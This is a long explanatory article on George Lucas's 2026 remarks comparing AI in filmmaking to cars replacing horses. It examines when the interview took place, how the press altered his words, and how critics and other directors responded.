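# George Lucas's 2026 remarks on AI as the future of filmmaking

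## Who is George Lucas, and what did he say about AI?

In July 2026 the American filmmaker George Lucas, who created *Star Wars*, drew wide criticism for remarks about artificial intelligence (AI). He called it "the future" and compared its opponents to people who stuck with the horse and buggy when cars arrived. The remarks appear in two short paragraphs near the end of *The Last Picture Show*, an interview feature by the journalist Andy Hazel for A Rabbit's Foot. Film, games and photography websites reported them in mid-July.

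Lucas's remarks drew attention partly because of his history with film technology. Gizmodo's *George Lucas Is Pro AI, Which Shouldn’t Be a Surprise* recalled that when he could not get a shot he wanted for *Star Wars*, he invented the means of making it, and that he held back his later *Star Wars* films until the technology had caught up with them. The remarks also drew attention because Christopher Nolan, the director of *The Odyssey*, had just praised young people for their suspicion of AI video. *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (Dunn, 2026) compared the two men's views. Hollywood was also arguing over generative AI, software trained on large collections of existing work that produces new images, video, sound or text on request. According to the photography site Fstoppers, much of the industry sees it as a threat to its livelihood.

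Lucas, born in 1944, grew up in Modesto, California, and studied film at the University of Southern California. He directed *American Graffiti* (1973) and then *Star Wars* (1977). Existing companies could not produce the visual effects (images made or altered outside live filming) he wanted for *Star Wars*, so in 1975 he founded Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) to produce them. He later pushed the industry towards digital editing and cameras. In 2012 he sold Lucasfilm, the production company that owns ILM, to Disney. He has kept his distance from the film business since the sale, according to AsiaOne's *George Lucas believes AI is the 'future' of movie making* (2026), and Hazel describes him as no longer directing. So when Lucas talks about what AI does "for us", he speaks as a retired director, not on behalf of ILM or Disney.

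The occasion for Hazel's interview with Lucas was not AI but the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art in Los Angeles, which Lucas founded with his wife, Mellody Hobson. The museum, which opened in September 2026, has 35 galleries, 300,000 square feet of space, and a collection of more than 100,000 paintings, illustrations, photographs and objects from film history. The collection includes Norman Rockwell, Robert Crumb and Jack Kirby, and Film Stories' *George Lucas on AI* observed that grander museums often consider these artists too commercial. Hazel mentions the failed attempts to build the museum in Chicago and San Francisco, the recent departure of two senior curators and Lucas's decision to take over as lead curator. Much of the rest of the article covers Lucas's youth, his films, his quarrels with studios and his dislike of focus groups. FlowingData, a blog about charts and data, noted that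 AI came up late in the conversation and wondered whether Lucas would hold the same opinion if he were still making films.

### From digital film to AI

Just before the AI passage, Lucas talks about his friends on the Film Foundation, which preserves old films. Some of them refuse to shoot digitally, and he imitates one protesting in a gravelly voice that *Lawrence of Arabia* was shot on film. Lucas answers that they all make cinema, the moving image, whatever equipment they use. "It's not a technology, it's an idea," he says.

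This rests on what Lucas said a little earlier, that the art of film lies in movement and that film must also carry emotion. If those two things make something cinema, it can be made with celluloid or a digital camera. Software would also qualify if it can produce moving pictures that stir an audience.

Hazel then says in his own words that the argument "extends to" AI. He does not include the question he asked, so it is unclear whether Lucas made the connection himself. Other writers accepted it. Film Stories took Lucas to be treating AI as another development like the switch to digital, and The A.V. Club read the remarks as an extension of his feelings about digital film in general.

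The link is weaker than it might appear. A definition of cinema that ignores equipment can establish that an AI-made film may still be a film, but it has no bearing on whether AI makes the work easier or whether anyone can resist it. Because it defines cinema by the finished moving image, it also leaves out how the image was made, which is the subject of Joshua Wolens's objection in PC Gamer's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like rejecting cars*. A digital camera records whatever is in front of it, while developers build generative AI out of other people's work, and Wolens thought it "a little obtuse" of Lucas not to grapple with that.

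### The passage on AI

Lucas's published quotes on AI total fewer than 150 words. They contain four claims: that AI makes films easier to make, that resisting it is like preferring the horse and buggy, that people can do nothing about it, and that AI can identify fakes where humans cannot. Any one of these could be true even if the other three were false, so they are best considered separately.

He begins, "Artificial intelligence means it's much easier for us to make movies." This is a claim about making films now, but he cites no film, tool or figure to support it. The evidence needed to check it depends on what he means. "Easier" could mean cheaper, faster, possible with a smaller crew, or possible for someone who never learned the craft, and "us" could mean directors with studio budgets or anybody with a laptop.

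Lucas then acts out someone who opposes cars and says, "Well, I believe the horse and the buggy is really where it's at." The man complains that cars break down and need gas, then says that before long somebody will turn them into tanks that kill people, and "It's terrible."

The man in this speech is right. Early cars did break down, they did need fuel, and armies did build tanks. Lucas presumably knows this. His point seems to be that a person can be right about every one of the harms and still see cars replace horses, so he is not accusing the opponents of AI of getting their facts wrong. This is a claim about how history goes, and it is much weaker than saying that AI is good for film or for anyone else.

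Lucas then raises his hands, Hazel reports, and says, "There's nothing you can do about it." After that comes "That's progress, it's the future."

The meaning of the remark depends on what "it" refers to. The sentences just before are about cars, but the passage as a whole is about AI, so the natural reading is that he is using cars as an analogy for AI. He could mean only that nobody can stop the technology from arriving, or he could be making the broader claim that nobody can change what studios and filmmakers do with it once it is here. The published words fit both readings, though what he says next counts against the broader one.

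Hazel then presses him about the dangers. The article says only that Lucas "acknowledges the risks", without naming any, but his reply suggests they were talking about fakes. He says that if people want a tool for spotting fakes and tracing their origin, AI can provide one, and adds, "Humans can't, we're not that smart."

Lucas treats two tasks as one here, judging whether AI made a picture and finding out where the picture came from. The first is done by a detector, software that estimates the answer from the picture itself and can be right without identifying who made it. The second usually requires something that travels with the file, such as a hidden signal or a signed record of how the picture was made. One method could work well even if the other worked badly. Lucas also makes a comparison with human beings, who in his view can do neither task. His claim begins with an "if", because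 somebody has to want such a system, and presumably build it and use it.

In the rest of his answer, Lucas says a human being is "responsible for what you say and what you do", and that anyone who does something illegal should be punished for it. He adds, "Whatever you do, you should be recognised. It's just like real life." "Recognised" might mean credited, as an artist is, but it more likely means identified, because he says it straight after talking about punishment. On that reading, his answer is coherent, with AI finding the fake and tracing it to its maker, who is then dealt with under the law.

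This is hard to reconcile with his raised hands a moment earlier, because a law against some uses of AI, with penalties that courts enforce, is something people can do about it. The most charitable reading is that Lucas thinks nobody can keep the technology out of filmmaking, but that society can and should punish people who misuse it. Many of his critics could agree with the second part.

### What the headlines changed

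Most outlets printed Lucas's quotations in full, but their paraphrases departed from what he said. Three of the best-known claims appear nowhere in the published interview: that he called AI's opponents Luddites, that he called resistance futile, and that he thinks AI can regulate itself.

*George Lucas szerint, aki ellenzi az AI-t, az gépromboló* (Králl, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Index, makes the Luddite comparison most explicit. Its headline translates roughly as "According to George Lucas, whoever opposes AI is a machine-breaker", and the line beneath it asks whether he is exaggerating or whether a person who is wary of AI really is a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s because it threatened their wages and their trade. Lucas's man with the buggy is a customer with old-fashioned tastes, who destroys nothing and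 whose job isn't threatened by cars. Calling him a Luddite introduces a dispute over jobs that Lucas never mentioned, and in a way it gives opponents of AI a better case than Lucas gave them.

"Futile" is a fairer paraphrase. Jordan Gerblick, in GamesRadar+'s *George Lucas says AI is "the future"*, has Lucas saying that "there's no point in resisting", and Fstoppers had him declaring the fight over. Lucas mentioned neither resistance nor a fight, but if people can do nothing about something, fighting it is futile. The word is therefore a fair summary of his view, though it would be wrong to present it as a quotation.

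The claim that AI can regulate itself is further from what Lucas said. Gerblick comes closest to making it, writing that Lucas thinks AI is "smart enough to self-correct". This probably comes from Hazel's own introduction to a quotation, which says Lucas "insists that AI can provide its own solutions". In the quotation itself, Lucas gives AI one task, identifying fakes and their sources, and leaves responsibility and punishment to humans. TechSpot correctly reported him as saying that the technology could help identify fake material and trace its origin.

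Some of the changes to Lucas's words were smaller. Tinney's *'Star Wars' Mastermind George Lucas Faces Backlash* (2026), on the gossip site RadarOnline, puts "AI is the Future of Filmmaking" in quotation marks, although Lucas said only "it's the future". Euronews' *George Lucas says AI is ‘the future’ of filmmaking* (2026) puts only the two words he did use in quotation marks. PetaPixel's *George Lucas Says ‘There’s Nothing You Can Do About AI’* (2026) replaces his "it" with "AI". Dunn replaced the horse and buggy remark with an ellipsis, so that "much easier for us to make movies" is followed directly by "There's nothing you can do about it". These changes don't reverse his meaning, but they make him sound blunter and specify what "it" refers to, which he had left a little unclear.

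The most important substitution is "generative AI", which TechSpot and FlowingData both used to introduce the passage. Lucas says only "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

### What "AI" can mean on a film

Filmmakers use the word for at least four sorts of work, and people who accept one sort often object to another.

The most disputed use of AI in filmmaking is generating footage. A video generation model produces moving images from a written description, a still image or existing footage. Developers usually train the model by adding random visual noise to an enormous number of video clips with descriptions attached and teaching it to remove the noise. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the user's description at each step. ILM's chief creative officer, Rob Bredow, presented a video of AI-generated creatures in a TED talk. The trade site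 80 Level criticized it in *Industrial Light & Magic's Chief Creative Promotes AI Slop*. According to TechSpot, the two-minute video showed hybrid animals, including a cross between a crocodile and a turtle.

Other tools alter footage that a camera has already recorded. They can make an actor look younger, reshape the mouth to fit dubbed dialogue, or put one person's face on another's body. The most extreme case is the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice, which a studio could in principle use in scenes the performer never played. American actors went on strike in 2023 partly over that prospect. Some software supplies only movement. Fortune (2023) described a tool from the start-up Krikey that automates the motion of animated characters and lets artists export the "skeleton" of a movement and apply it to their own characters.

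Similarly, some voice tools clone a voice from recordings and can then speak lines its owner never said, while others alter a performance the actor gave. On *The Brutalist* (2024), the filmmakers used Respeecher to correct the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. The A.V. Club placed that at the mild end of a range of uses, with the wholesale regeneration of a blockbuster at the other end.

AI can also help with tedious work such as rotoscoping, which means cutting an actor out of one background so they can be placed in front of another. An artist working by hand traces the actor's outline in every frame, including each loose strand of hair. At the usual 24 frames a second, a ten-second shot needs 240 outlines. AI software can find the outline and track it from one frame to the next. The artist then fixes the mistakes, and if the result works, the audience sees nothing unusual.

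The "much easier" claim is most plausible for this last kind of work, which also angers viewers least. Their anger is mostly about generation. Digital Camera World's *I grew up idolizing George Lucas* objected specifically to AI that "scrapes existing works, regardless of copyright". Lucas does not distinguish between the two, so it is unclear whether he was thinking of a tidier way to cut out an actor or of a film with no actors in it.

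Lucas says that AI makes films easier to make, but he also doesn't say what will happen to the people who currently do the hard parts. If AI cuts an effects artist's week of tracing to an afternoon, the artist may lose most of a week's pay. Nor does he mention consent, either from performers to being replicated or from artists to having their work used in training. He proposes punishing illegal acts, but that helps only where the law already forbids the act, and whether it forbids such training is a large part of what the two sides dispute. His silence on training is a little surprising because earlier in the same interview he says he wants people to know that the work he collects is "actual art". Much of that work is illustration and comic art, and image models are trained on pictures of that kind.

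Lucas may have said more about AI than was published, since Hazel was writing a profile of him and his museum and chose which quotations to keep. The A.V. Club made the same allowance when it complained that Lucas offers few specifics. TechSpot went further, concluding that Lucas "appears to view these concerns as manageable consequences of inevitable progress", referring to concerns about jobs, likenesses and training. That may well be his view, but he does not mention any of the three in the published interview.

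## When did he say it, and how did it become news in July 2026?

Lucas probably made the remarks about two years before they were published in May, but the July headlines made it sound as if he had just spoken.

Hazel's interview appears in issue 15 of A Rabbit's Foot, a London film and culture magazine edited by the producer Charles Finch. The issue is about science fiction, and the magazine timed it to the 79th Cannes Film Festival in May 2026. The bookshop Golden Hare Books, in its listing *A RABBIT'S FOOT ISSUE 15 SCI FI*, said it would come out that month, "ahead of the Cannes Film Festival". It was out by 14 May, when Finch's *The Sci-fi issue has landed* was already on the magazine's website.

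Nobody selling the issue used Lucas's views on AI to promote it. Golden Hare Books advertised a "rare, candid" interview with the creator of *Star Wars*. *A Rabbit's Foot #15*, on the shop and magazine blog magCulture, summarised the interview as a piece about the museum. Finch's introduction brings up AI several times and recommends an essay on how seriously philanthropists take "the AI threat", but it doesn't mention Lucas. Buyers of the £20 magazine could presumably have read the AI passage in May. The printed and online versions are probably much the same, since the phrase magCulture quotes about the museum, "his most personal and grandest legacy", also appears in the online introduction. The press didn't report that any of those readers found the passage shocking.

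### How the story spread

The interview was on the A Rabbit's Foot website by 2 July. Later in July, The A.V. Club said the magazine had published it "earlier this month", which suggests it went online on 1 or 2 July. General coverage began almost two weeks later.

That coverage started on Tuesday 14 July. SuperHeroHype published *‘It’s the Future’* (2026) at 16:47 UTC. The games site Kotaku ran Kenneth Shepard's *George Lucas Goes To The Dark Side, Says AI Is ‘The Future’* (2026) the same day, as did GamesRadar+ and the film news site Dark Horizons with their own articles. It isn't clear who found the passage first. PC Gamer credited Kotaku, while the entertainment site Pajiba credited the trade paper Variety, so the story reached other newsrooms by at least two routes. Of these articles, only SuperHeroHype's has a known hour of publication, so others may have appeared earlier.

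The Guardian followed on 15 July. AInauten's *George Lucas likens AI sceptics to luddites clinging to horses and carts*, an aggregator page, preserves the Guardian's headline and shows that the Luddite comparison was circulating within a day. PetaPixel also covered the remarks on the 15th, and Euronews did on the 16th. By the 17th coverage had turned to the reaction, and Tinney reported a "backlash" in a piece labelled "exclusive", although the publication containing the remarks had been on sale for two months.

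Several of these outlets gave Lucas's age as 82, which was correct in July, though Hazel had given it as 81. Updating his age was ordinary good practice, but it gave readers the impression that he was 82 when he made the remarks and was talking about the AI of summer 2026. There are good reasons to doubt this.

### When the conversation took place

Hazel sets his opening scene on "a mild morning in Cannes", "not long after" Francis Ford Coppola presented Lucas with an honorary Palme d'Or. Festival de Cannes' *George Lucas* (2024) dates the presentation to 25 May 2024, so the first morning that fits Hazel's account, taken literally, is Sunday 26 May 2024.

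Two other details, Lucas's age and the museum's opening, don't fit that date. Lucas was born on 14 May 1944, according to the film journal Senses of Cinema, so he had only just turned 80 when he collected the award, as Iorizzo noted at the time in *George Lucas says perseverance is key to filmmaking*. He was 81 from May 2025 to May 2026. Hazel describes the museum as less than a year from opening. That was true only from late September 2025, because the museum opened on 22 September 2026.

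Those details show when Hazel finished writing, but not necessarily when he met Lucas. A writer who returns to an old interview will naturally update the subject's age and the background, including the departure of the two curators "in recent months". If everything in the article was accurate when Hazel finished it, he did so between late September 2025 and early May 2026. The Cannes festival didn't take place in those months, so the conversation could have happened in the same period only if Lucas was in Cannes out of season and "not long after" means at least sixteen months.

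May 2025 is a better alternative. Lucas turned 81 during that year's festival, so his age would be right. But the award was then a year old and the museum's opening was still sixteen months away, so Hazel would still have had to revise the museum passage. No report of Lucas visiting Cannes that May has come to light, but a private visit might have gone unreported. He says in *An encounter with George Lucas*, the Festival de Cannes' extracts from his 2024 public talk, that he has often come to the town, so the lack of a report is weaker evidence against a visit than it would be for someone who rarely goes there.

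Film Stories placed the interview at Cannes in May, the same month and venue as some remarks on AI by the actor Demi Moore, and seems to have meant May 2026. It gave no source. The magazine was out by 14 May 2026, Lucas's 82nd birthday, and the bookshop had promised it before the festival started. A conversation at that festival could hardly have been printed in time, and Hazel would have had little reason to call Lucas 81.

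The quotations also suggest that the remarks date from 2024. On 24 May that year, the day before the award, Lucas talked about his career for around an hour and a half in front of hundreds of fans. Hazel reports that he told "the Cannes audience" he is a stubborn man who didn't like people telling him how to make his movies, and press reports of the 2024 talk contain almost the same sentence. Hazel's article also includes a story Lucas told at that talk, about pitching *Star Wars* to a Fox executive with dogs piloting the spaceships, and his defence of Jar Jar Binks, the comic alien whom many fans of the first films hated. TheWrap reported him telling the 2024 audience that people had once wanted to get rid of the robot C-3PO as well, that they had then objected to the teddy-bear Ewoks, and that *Star Wars* had always been for kids. Hazel's article includes the same points in much the same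 order.

This evidence is limited because Lucas has told some of these stories for decades and could have told them again in any year. Hazel also plainly drew on the public talk for at least one line. If he drew on it for others, the resemblance shows only that he attended the talk or read about it, not when he interviewed Lucas. He certainly interviewed Lucas in person at some point, because he describes Lucas's gestures and mentions Mellody Hobson watching the interview "attentively".

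Most likely, the two men spoke in late May 2024, and Hazel wrote or revised the article between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. A magazine might well hold such an interview for a science fiction issue, or until the museum was nearly ready. This is an inference, since neither Hazel nor the magazine appears to have said publicly when they spoke, and it may have been later.

The date affects how to read "much easier for us to make movies". In May 2024, OpenAI had shown its video generation model Sora but hadn't yet released it to the public. By the time Lucas's words made news, OpenAI had scrapped Sora, which Film Stories attributed to its "ruinously expensive" running costs. If Lucas spoke in 2024, most filmmakers hadn't yet been able to try that sort of tool, and his remark, though in the present tense, was closer to a forecast.

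### He had said it before

Lucas's ten-minute interview with Brut, a French online video outlet, is another reason to consider May 2024. During that year's festival, Brut asked him what he thought about using AI in filmmaking. Bold Entrance's *George Lucas Thinks Filmmakers Need to Embrace Artificial Intelligence* reported his answer. Brut posted the video on 24 May, the day of the public talk.

Lucas began with ILM's work, from the miniatures, stop motion and motion control cameras (cameras on motorised rigs that can repeat a move exactly) of the first *Star Wars* to the digital effects of *Jurassic Park*. "Well, we've been using it for 25 years, and it's not AI," he said, explaining that ILM had pioneered much of the digital technology. He called AI in filmmaking "inevitable" and compared opposing it to doubting that cars would ever work and deciding to "just stick with the horses".

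Hazel's article leaves open whether Lucas himself connects AI with the move to digital film. He did at least in 2024, when Brut asked him about AI and he answered with the history of digital effects. His remark "It's not AI" shows that he knew the two were different, though in his comparison with cars he treats the difference as unimportant.

Lucas uses the comparison with horses and cars slightly differently in the two interviews. In the Brut version, the man who prefers horses thinks cars won't work, and he is wrong. In Hazel's article, he is right about the harms, but that changes nothing. The Brut version doesn't address critics who worry about jobs or consent, because they don't dispute that AI works. Hazel's version allows for their complaints, though Lucas then seems resigned to the harms. The difference may not reflect a change in his views, since he gave the two versions within a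 few days of each other if he met Hazel when the evidence suggests.

### Why the second version travelled further

Much of the coverage of the Brut interview focused on Lucas's criticism of Hollywood rather than his remarks on AI. On 25 May, JOE (2024) led with his complaint that studios only want sequels and remakes. Three days later, in Fortune, Hetzner (2024) also focused on Hollywood's lack of imagination, and pointed out that Lucas had taken part of the idea for *Star Wars* from *Flash Gordon*. Bold Entrance put AI in its headline, and users of at least one games forum discussed his answer about AI. There is no sign of a reaction like the one in July 2026.

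The difference is probably partly due to what else editors had to choose from. Nervousness about AI can't fully explain it, since Hollywood was also nervous in May 2024, six months after the actors' strike ended. Editors then could write about a major award, Lucas's defence of the *Star Wars* prequels, or his attack on the studios, one of which had bought *Star Wars* from him. AI came up about halfway through a ten-minute video. In July 2026 they had a long profile about a museum, with two paragraphs on AI that anyone could copy and paste. Dark Horizons' *George Lucas* also put his dislike of fan feedback in its headline, but most outlets used only the AI remarks.

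By 2026 the remarks also fitted a story that reporters were already telling about filmmakers who were receptive to AI. The Guardian described Lucas as joining a "growing chorus" of them. Shepard complained that every day seemed to bring a new story about someone in film promoting the technology. Film Stories quoted Moore, who had said at Cannes in May that fighting AI was "a battle that we will lose".

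Lucas's old company had also made things worse for him. PC Gamer opened its report by recalling a video of AI-generated creatures that ILM's Rob Bredow had presented just over a year before, and called the creatures "risible". That video didn't exist in May 2024, so a writer who disliked his answer to Brut had nothing comparable from Lucasfilm to hold against him.

The comparisons with Christopher Nolan also made Lucas seem to be taking the other side in a current argument. Nolan made his comments after the magazine had gone to print, so Lucas can't have been answering them. If the 2024 date is right, Lucas spoke about two years before the argument.

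### Since July 2026

Lucas does not appear to have clarified, withdrawn or repeated his remarks since. The opening of the museum put him back in front of reporters ten weeks after the criticism began, but no statement from him about AI has come to light in coverage of the opening or in the weeks up to early December. He may have said something in a broadcast or at an event that nobody wrote up.

He may be silent because he thinks his critics are wrong and not worth answering, or because nobody has asked him. Either way, the passage in Hazel's article is still the latest published account of what he thinks about AI, and his views as of 2026, after two more years of the technology, may not be on record.

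## How did critics, fans and other filmmakers respond?

Nearly all the people who answered Lucas by name in July 2026 were journalists, and several wrote as disappointed admirers. Digital Camera World's writer had grown up idolising him and had defended even the *Star Wars* prequels. Gizmodo admitted it was "a little disappointing" to hear a hero speak well of something you may not like. Kotaku and Euronews both joked that he had turned to the dark side. The critics' most interesting argument used Lucas's own words against him.

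### Can an AI film carry feeling?

Lucas told Hazel in the interview that people go to the movies because the stories move them, and that he and Steven Spielberg have always agreed that "what you're selling, in the end, is emotion". Digital Camera World quoted that line and said he "skewers his own argument". Its writer believes that the human element makes something art, and that generative AI strips it out and leaves "a creative husk".

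Shepard made much the same complaint about another passage, in which Lucas says you make a movie by finding someone who knows how to make movies and has a story to tell. Shepard thought this contradicted Lucas's belief that the future belongs to AI, since people are using AI "to remove the human element".

Lucas's remarks aren't obviously contradictory. He says only that a film has to produce emotion. Digital Camera World's conclusion also depends on the beliefs that the emotion must come from the people who made the film and that generative AI cuts those people out, neither of which Lucas states.

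Lucas would probably reject the objection that AI cuts people out. He thinks cinema is an idea and not a technology, so the story still belongs to the person telling it, and AI is another tool for getting it onto a screen. That is convincing when software separates an actor from a background, because the actor's performance is unchanged. It is less convincing when a director types a sentence and a video generation model returns a scene. The director may have decided that a woman should look frightened, but the model determined how her mouth moves, how long she holds the look and where the light falls, and much of what an audience feels comes from those details. The director can reject the scene and ask for another, which is a kind of authorship, but it is closer to choosing between takes than to acting in one.

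He also seems not to think that the emotion has to start with the maker. "If you like it, it's good," he tells A Rabbit's Foot, and if you don't, it's bad, and no expert can overrule you. On that view, a film that made people cry would be good even if nobody had felt anything while making it. Plenty of people will find this hard to accept. Someone moved by a love letter may well feel cheated on learning that a chatbot wrote it. But Lucas is at least consistent, since he defends the comic art in his museum the same way.

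In May, Davies (2026) reported in *Steven Spielberg shares true feelings on AI takeover of Hollywood creative jobs* on Spielberg's appearance on a podcast hosted by Michelle Obama and Craig Robinson. Spielberg accepted that AI could do good in medicine, but he opposed letting it replace creative people because he thinks computers can't replicate genuine emotional understanding. He and Lucas, an old friend, may disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Lucas never claims that AI understands emotion and doesn't recommend replacing people.

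The actor and director Ben Affleck doubts AI's artistic abilities but still wants filmmakers to use it. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that "Art is knowing when to stop", and that this would be very difficult for AI to learn because it is a matter of taste. He thought AI could imitate Elizabethan verse but could not write Shakespeare. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’*, reported that Netflix had spent up to $600 million to buy Affleck's AI filmmaking start-up. Probably the best answer to Shepard on Lucas's behalf is that if the software has no taste, somebody with taste has to run it, although Affleck has had a lot of money at stake.

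Christopher Nolan thinks audiences have already settled part of the argument about AI by rejecting it. In an AFP interview published in Oman Observer as *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan* (2026), he said he had never seen a technology that investors had adopted so successfully and the public had "so thoroughly rejected". He cited how quickly young people dismiss AI videos as "slop". According to tbreak (2026), he also pointed to the box office success of *Backrooms* and *Obsession*, two horror films that use practical effects. These examples are evidence that people dislike a certain kind of online clip and will pay for some films made without AI, but they don't show whether people would reject a good film made with it. AFP also noted that chatbots have attracted millions of users.

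Osmonbekov presented Nolan's *The Odyssey* as a counterweight to Hollywood's enthusiasm for AI. The film took $264 million worldwide in its opening weekend, against a production budget of $250 million. The headline's claim that it had made back its budget in three days is generous, because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales and the budget excludes marketing. It is also hard to credit the film's success to the absence of AI. Paul Dergarabedian, the box office analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, praised the film's handmade quality, but he also said that Nolan's name alone makes a film a must-see, and Nolan's films were drawing crowds long before the debate over AI video.

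Netflix told shareholders that it had used AI in roughly 300 of its titles in 2026. Subscribers probably watched many of them without noticing the AI. A fair test of Nolan's claim would need a film of similar size and quality that openly relied on generated footage, and neither side has pointed to one.

### Whose hands are on the tools?

Gizmodo granted that Lucas's optimism about AI was in character, since ILM had all but pioneered the modern use of computers in cinema. But it argued that humans were using those computers, while AI "takes that out of humans' hands".

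ILM's Rob Bredow had offered a reply to this a year earlier. *TED 2025* (Bredow, 2025), his account of the talk in which he showed the AI-generated creatures, calls his theme "Artist-Driven Innovation" and argues that the artist's creative voice matters more than ever. He discussed the opening shot of the first *Star Wars*, which ILM filmed with a motion control rig called the Dykstraflex. The rig literally took the camera out of human hands, but people had planned the moves. Bredow hopes artists will direct AI in a similar way.

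ILM's experience with face swapping gives both sides some support. Fortune (2022) reported Bredow's account that machine learning could produce results in seconds for a job that once took ten artists six weeks, after people had trained the system on the right material. He stressed that the algorithm was only one of many tools the company used. AI was therefore part of ILM's ordinary computer work years before anyone was angry with Lucas about it, which doesn't fit the clean break Gizmodo describes between computers that people use and AI that replaces them. But ten artists working for six weeks make many decisions by hand, and machine learning had removed most of those decisions.

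How much control an artist keeps depends on the tool and on how patiently they use it. Viewers may dislike the result even when an artist is in charge. PC Gamer, for example, described Bredow's creatures as a declaration of "creative bankruptcy".

### Nothing to lose, and nothing specific

Other critics pointed to Lucas's own circumstances. Sanford (2026) wrote in Pajiba's *George Lucas Is Latest and Least-Surprising Director To Praise AI* that AI "is not going to take George Lucas's job", so he needn't worry about its wider effects. Sanford expects studios to use AI as an excuse to hire fewer people. FlowingData similarly asked whether Lucas would think the same if he were still making films, and PetaPixel noted that he hadn't made one in some years.

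This is a weak reply to Lucas, because whether he has anything to lose has no bearing on whether his prediction is right. He also took this attitude to new technology when he did have something to lose. He shot *Attack of the Clones* digitally when no other Hollywood blockbuster had done so. Sanford himself recalls a story from Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, who said he preferred film, and Lucas lectured him on why digital was simpler and cheaper.

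Nobody can answer FlowingData's question for Lucas, but directors who still work disagree about AI. Gareth Edwards and George Miller are enthusiastic about it and Nolan and Rian Johnson are not, so being in work clearly doesn't decide the matter. The kind of work may matter more. Studios would replace almost anyone else before a famous director like Nolan or Lucas. The effects artists, crew members and background actors who have most to fear hardly appear in the coverage.

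Sanford's objection is more useful when applied to Lucas's word "us". AI may make filmmaking easier for the person who has the idea for the film, but that doesn't mean the other people who work on it will be better off, and some of them may no longer be hired.

The A.V. Club complained that Lucas gave few specifics, but Hazel chose what to print, so Lucas may have said more. Digital Camera World also acknowledged that it was responding to "a few words" and that Lucas's views might be closer to its own than they seemed. This excuses Lucas but doesn't support his claim. Although he can say that cinema is an idea without naming a tool, he can't show that AI makes films much easier to make without mentioning something it has made easier.

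Oddly, his critics didn't press him on the claim that AI makes filmmaking easier. Digital Camera World wrote that it "can't argue with that". Shepard disputed whether easier meant better, and quoted Yoda's warning in *The Empire Strikes Back* that the dark side is "quicker, easier, more seductive". It's a good joke at Lucas's expense, but he founded ILM to make impossible shots possible, and few people think he was wrong to want that.

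### How large was the backlash?

The claim that Lucas had shocked Hollywood comes from Tinney, who reported on 17 July that the remarks had "ignited a fierce debate" across the industry. Tinney's evidence was quotations from two anonymous sources. A "veteran Hollywood source" said the comments had shocked many filmmakers, and "another industry insider" said they had upset artists who feared that studios would take the remarks as approval for automation. Neither source named a filmmaker or artist who felt that way.

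Less than four hours later, The News International's *'Star Wars' creator George Lucas sparks Hollywood uproar after bold prediction* (2026) repeated both quotations. It credited Radar Online but merged Radar Online's two sources into one, attributing both quotations to the veteran. A reader who saw both stories might think that two newsrooms had found angry filmmakers, when the second had only copied the first.

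Nobody outside Radar Online can check what its anonymous sources said or how many people they spoke for. The sources may well be real, since people who work in film have good reasons not to criticise Lucas in public, and some effects artists were probably upset.

No named director, actor, effects artist or union official is known to have responded to Lucas's remarks, and neither is anyone speaking for Lucasfilm or Disney. Nolan comes closest. His comments on AI ran in the same week as the Lucas story, and headlines presented the two directors as arguing. He has also been president of the Directors Guild of America, the directors' union, since September 2025, according to Martin Cid Magazine. But he gave his interview to The Telegraph about a week before *The Odyssey* opened on 17 July, when the Lucas story had yet to spread. His remarks to AFP don't mention Lucas, and neither do the passages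 that Dawn and Dunn quoted from his podcast interview of 14 July.

Public reaction is even harder to measure. Gizmodo's article had 29 reader comments, TechSpot's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like choosing the horse and buggy* (2026) had 16, and the article on Fstoppers had one. A comment on the discussion site Lemmy got 47 upvotes, but it contained only the text of Shepard's article, pasted in by a user who couldn't get Kotaku's website to load properly, so the upvotes may have been thanks. Euronews offered its report in thirteen languages, so the story spread widely, but that reflects what editors thought people would click on. No opinion poll about the remarks has turned up.

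Most of the writers who expressed a view on film, games and technology websites were critical, so "backlash" is a fair word for the response there. These writers aren't a cross-section of film audiences, and several had objected to AI before Lucas said anything. Supporters were scarce. Fstoppers came closest, suggesting that when the man who built ILM says the fight is over, "it's worth hearing him out, even if you disagree". But it also said his answer about fakes might sound reassuring or naive, depending on how the reader's part of the industry was doing.

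### Where other filmmakers stand

Many well-known filmmakers had taken positions on AI before news of Lucas's remarks broke, and those who had worked on *Star Wars* were as divided as the rest.

Gareth Edwards, who directed *Rogue One*, is among the filmmakers most enthusiastic about AI. TechSpot quoted him calling generative AI a "genius at helping you", with an expletive. But he is much less sure than Lucas about what comes next. "We don't know where it's going to go," he said in remarks that Gizmodo reported in May 2026, and he called anyone who claims to know exactly what will happen over the next five years a liar.

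George Miller, the director of the *Mad Max* films, is enthusiastic about AI. According to Briefly's *Mad Max Director George Miller Makes Silly Pro-AI Comments*, he told an Australian AI film festival that the technology is "here to stay". He described it as perhaps the fastest-evolving tool for making moving images, and as "way more egalitarian". Miller hopes it will let people without money or connections make films, whereas Lucas says only that filmmaking will be easier for "us".

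Martin Scorsese has gone further than either of them, at least in practice, by becoming an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company that develops AI image models. The news came out in June 2026. The move is striking because Scorsese founded the Film Foundation, some of whose members Lucas had teased for refusing to shoot digitally. But an advisory role doesn't show how far someone thinks AI should go, and a person might take one to restrain a company as well as to help it.

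Demi Moore said at Cannes that people who fought AI would lose, and that finding ways to work with it was "a more valuable path to take". She regards AI as unavoidable, but she didn't say that it was good for film.

Ron Howard, who acted in *American Graffiti* and directed *Solo: A Star Wars Story*, wouldn't commit himself. *Ron Howard Thinks Audiences Will Decide Whether AI Films Succeed* quotes him in June as saying "we don't really know", though he expected there to be room for all of it. He shared his colleagues' worries and wanted them to work out the legal and cultural rules themselves, but he thought that "audiences are ultimately going to tell us". Lucas would presumably find that odd, since he tells Hazel that the audience "doesn't know what they want to see". But he also judges whether a film is good only by how the audience feels.

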